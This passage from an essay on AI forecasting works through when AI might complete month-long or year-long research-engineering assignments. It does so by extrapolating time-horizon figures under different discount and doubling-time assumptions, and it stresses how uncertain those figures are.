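Ho's end-of-year probabilities can be checked in a few weeks, but the results will barely test the forecasts. If the three tasks are independent, Ho's probabilities imply a 77% chance that AI will fail all of them. Success on even one would be more informative.

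These forecasts come from a small group of people who read each other's work, so their errors aren't independent. The record gives little reason to add a large fixed delay to every benchmark forecast. There is more reason to distrust anyone's estimate of the speed-up, because the same group lowered its estimate sharply in 2025 and raised it sharply in 2026.

### A worked forecast for AI research engineers

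AI research engineers write and run the experiments that AI companies use to improve their models. They make a good worked example because OpenAI has published success rates on their real assignments for two dates. The earlier reconstruction from those figures gave a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 13 minutes in October.

METR's last usable estimate of AI's time horizon on benchmarks, from the spring, was at least 16 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would be about 45 hours by mid-October, or 20 times the horizon on real work. The forecast is for when AI will have a 50% chance of completing an assignment that takes an engineer a month (160 hours) or a year (2,000 hours).

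Benchmarks alone imply that AI is 1.8 doublings, or seven months, away from completing a month-long assignment. A constant 20-fold discount adds 4.3 doublings, or 17 months. For slower growth, the table uses doubling times of five months, which the OpenAI figures imply, and eight months, which would mean that performance improves half as fast on real work as on benchmarks.

| Assumption | Month-long assignment | Year-long assignment |
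|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks alone, doubling every 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| Constant discount of 20, doubling every 4 months | November 2028 | January 2030 |
| No discount, doubling every 8 months | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Discount of 20, doubling every 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| Discount of 20, doubling every 8 months | November 2030 | April 2033 |

The discount alone delays the date for a month's work by 17 months, and slower growth alone delays it by 7. For a year's work, the discount still adds 17 months, but slower growth adds 22. Together they delay the month-long assignment by three and a half years, more than the sum of the two separate delays, because the discount adds doublings and slower growth makes every doubling take longer.

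Once the discount is applied, the growth rate affects the forecast dates most. If the true discount is 10 instead of 20, the date in the second row moves only four months earlier. But lengthening the doubling time from five months to eight delays the month-long assignment by a year and a half. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about this growth rate, and we can't determine which side is right from two sets of OpenAI figures seven months apart.

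Requiring more reliable work could change the forecast even more. The reconstructed 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, and extending that trend puts a month-long assignment in 2044. Changing each figure by just one minute, to 12 and 17, would move the date to 2037, so the data are far too weak to support either date.

These dates are not estimates of when companies would stop employing research engineers. Engineers also persuade colleagues to share computing power and decide when to abandon a project, and OpenAI's assignments may include little of either. The calculation also leaves out any further speed-up in AI research, which would make every date earlier. The AI Futures Project expects 2027 mainly because of such a speed-up.
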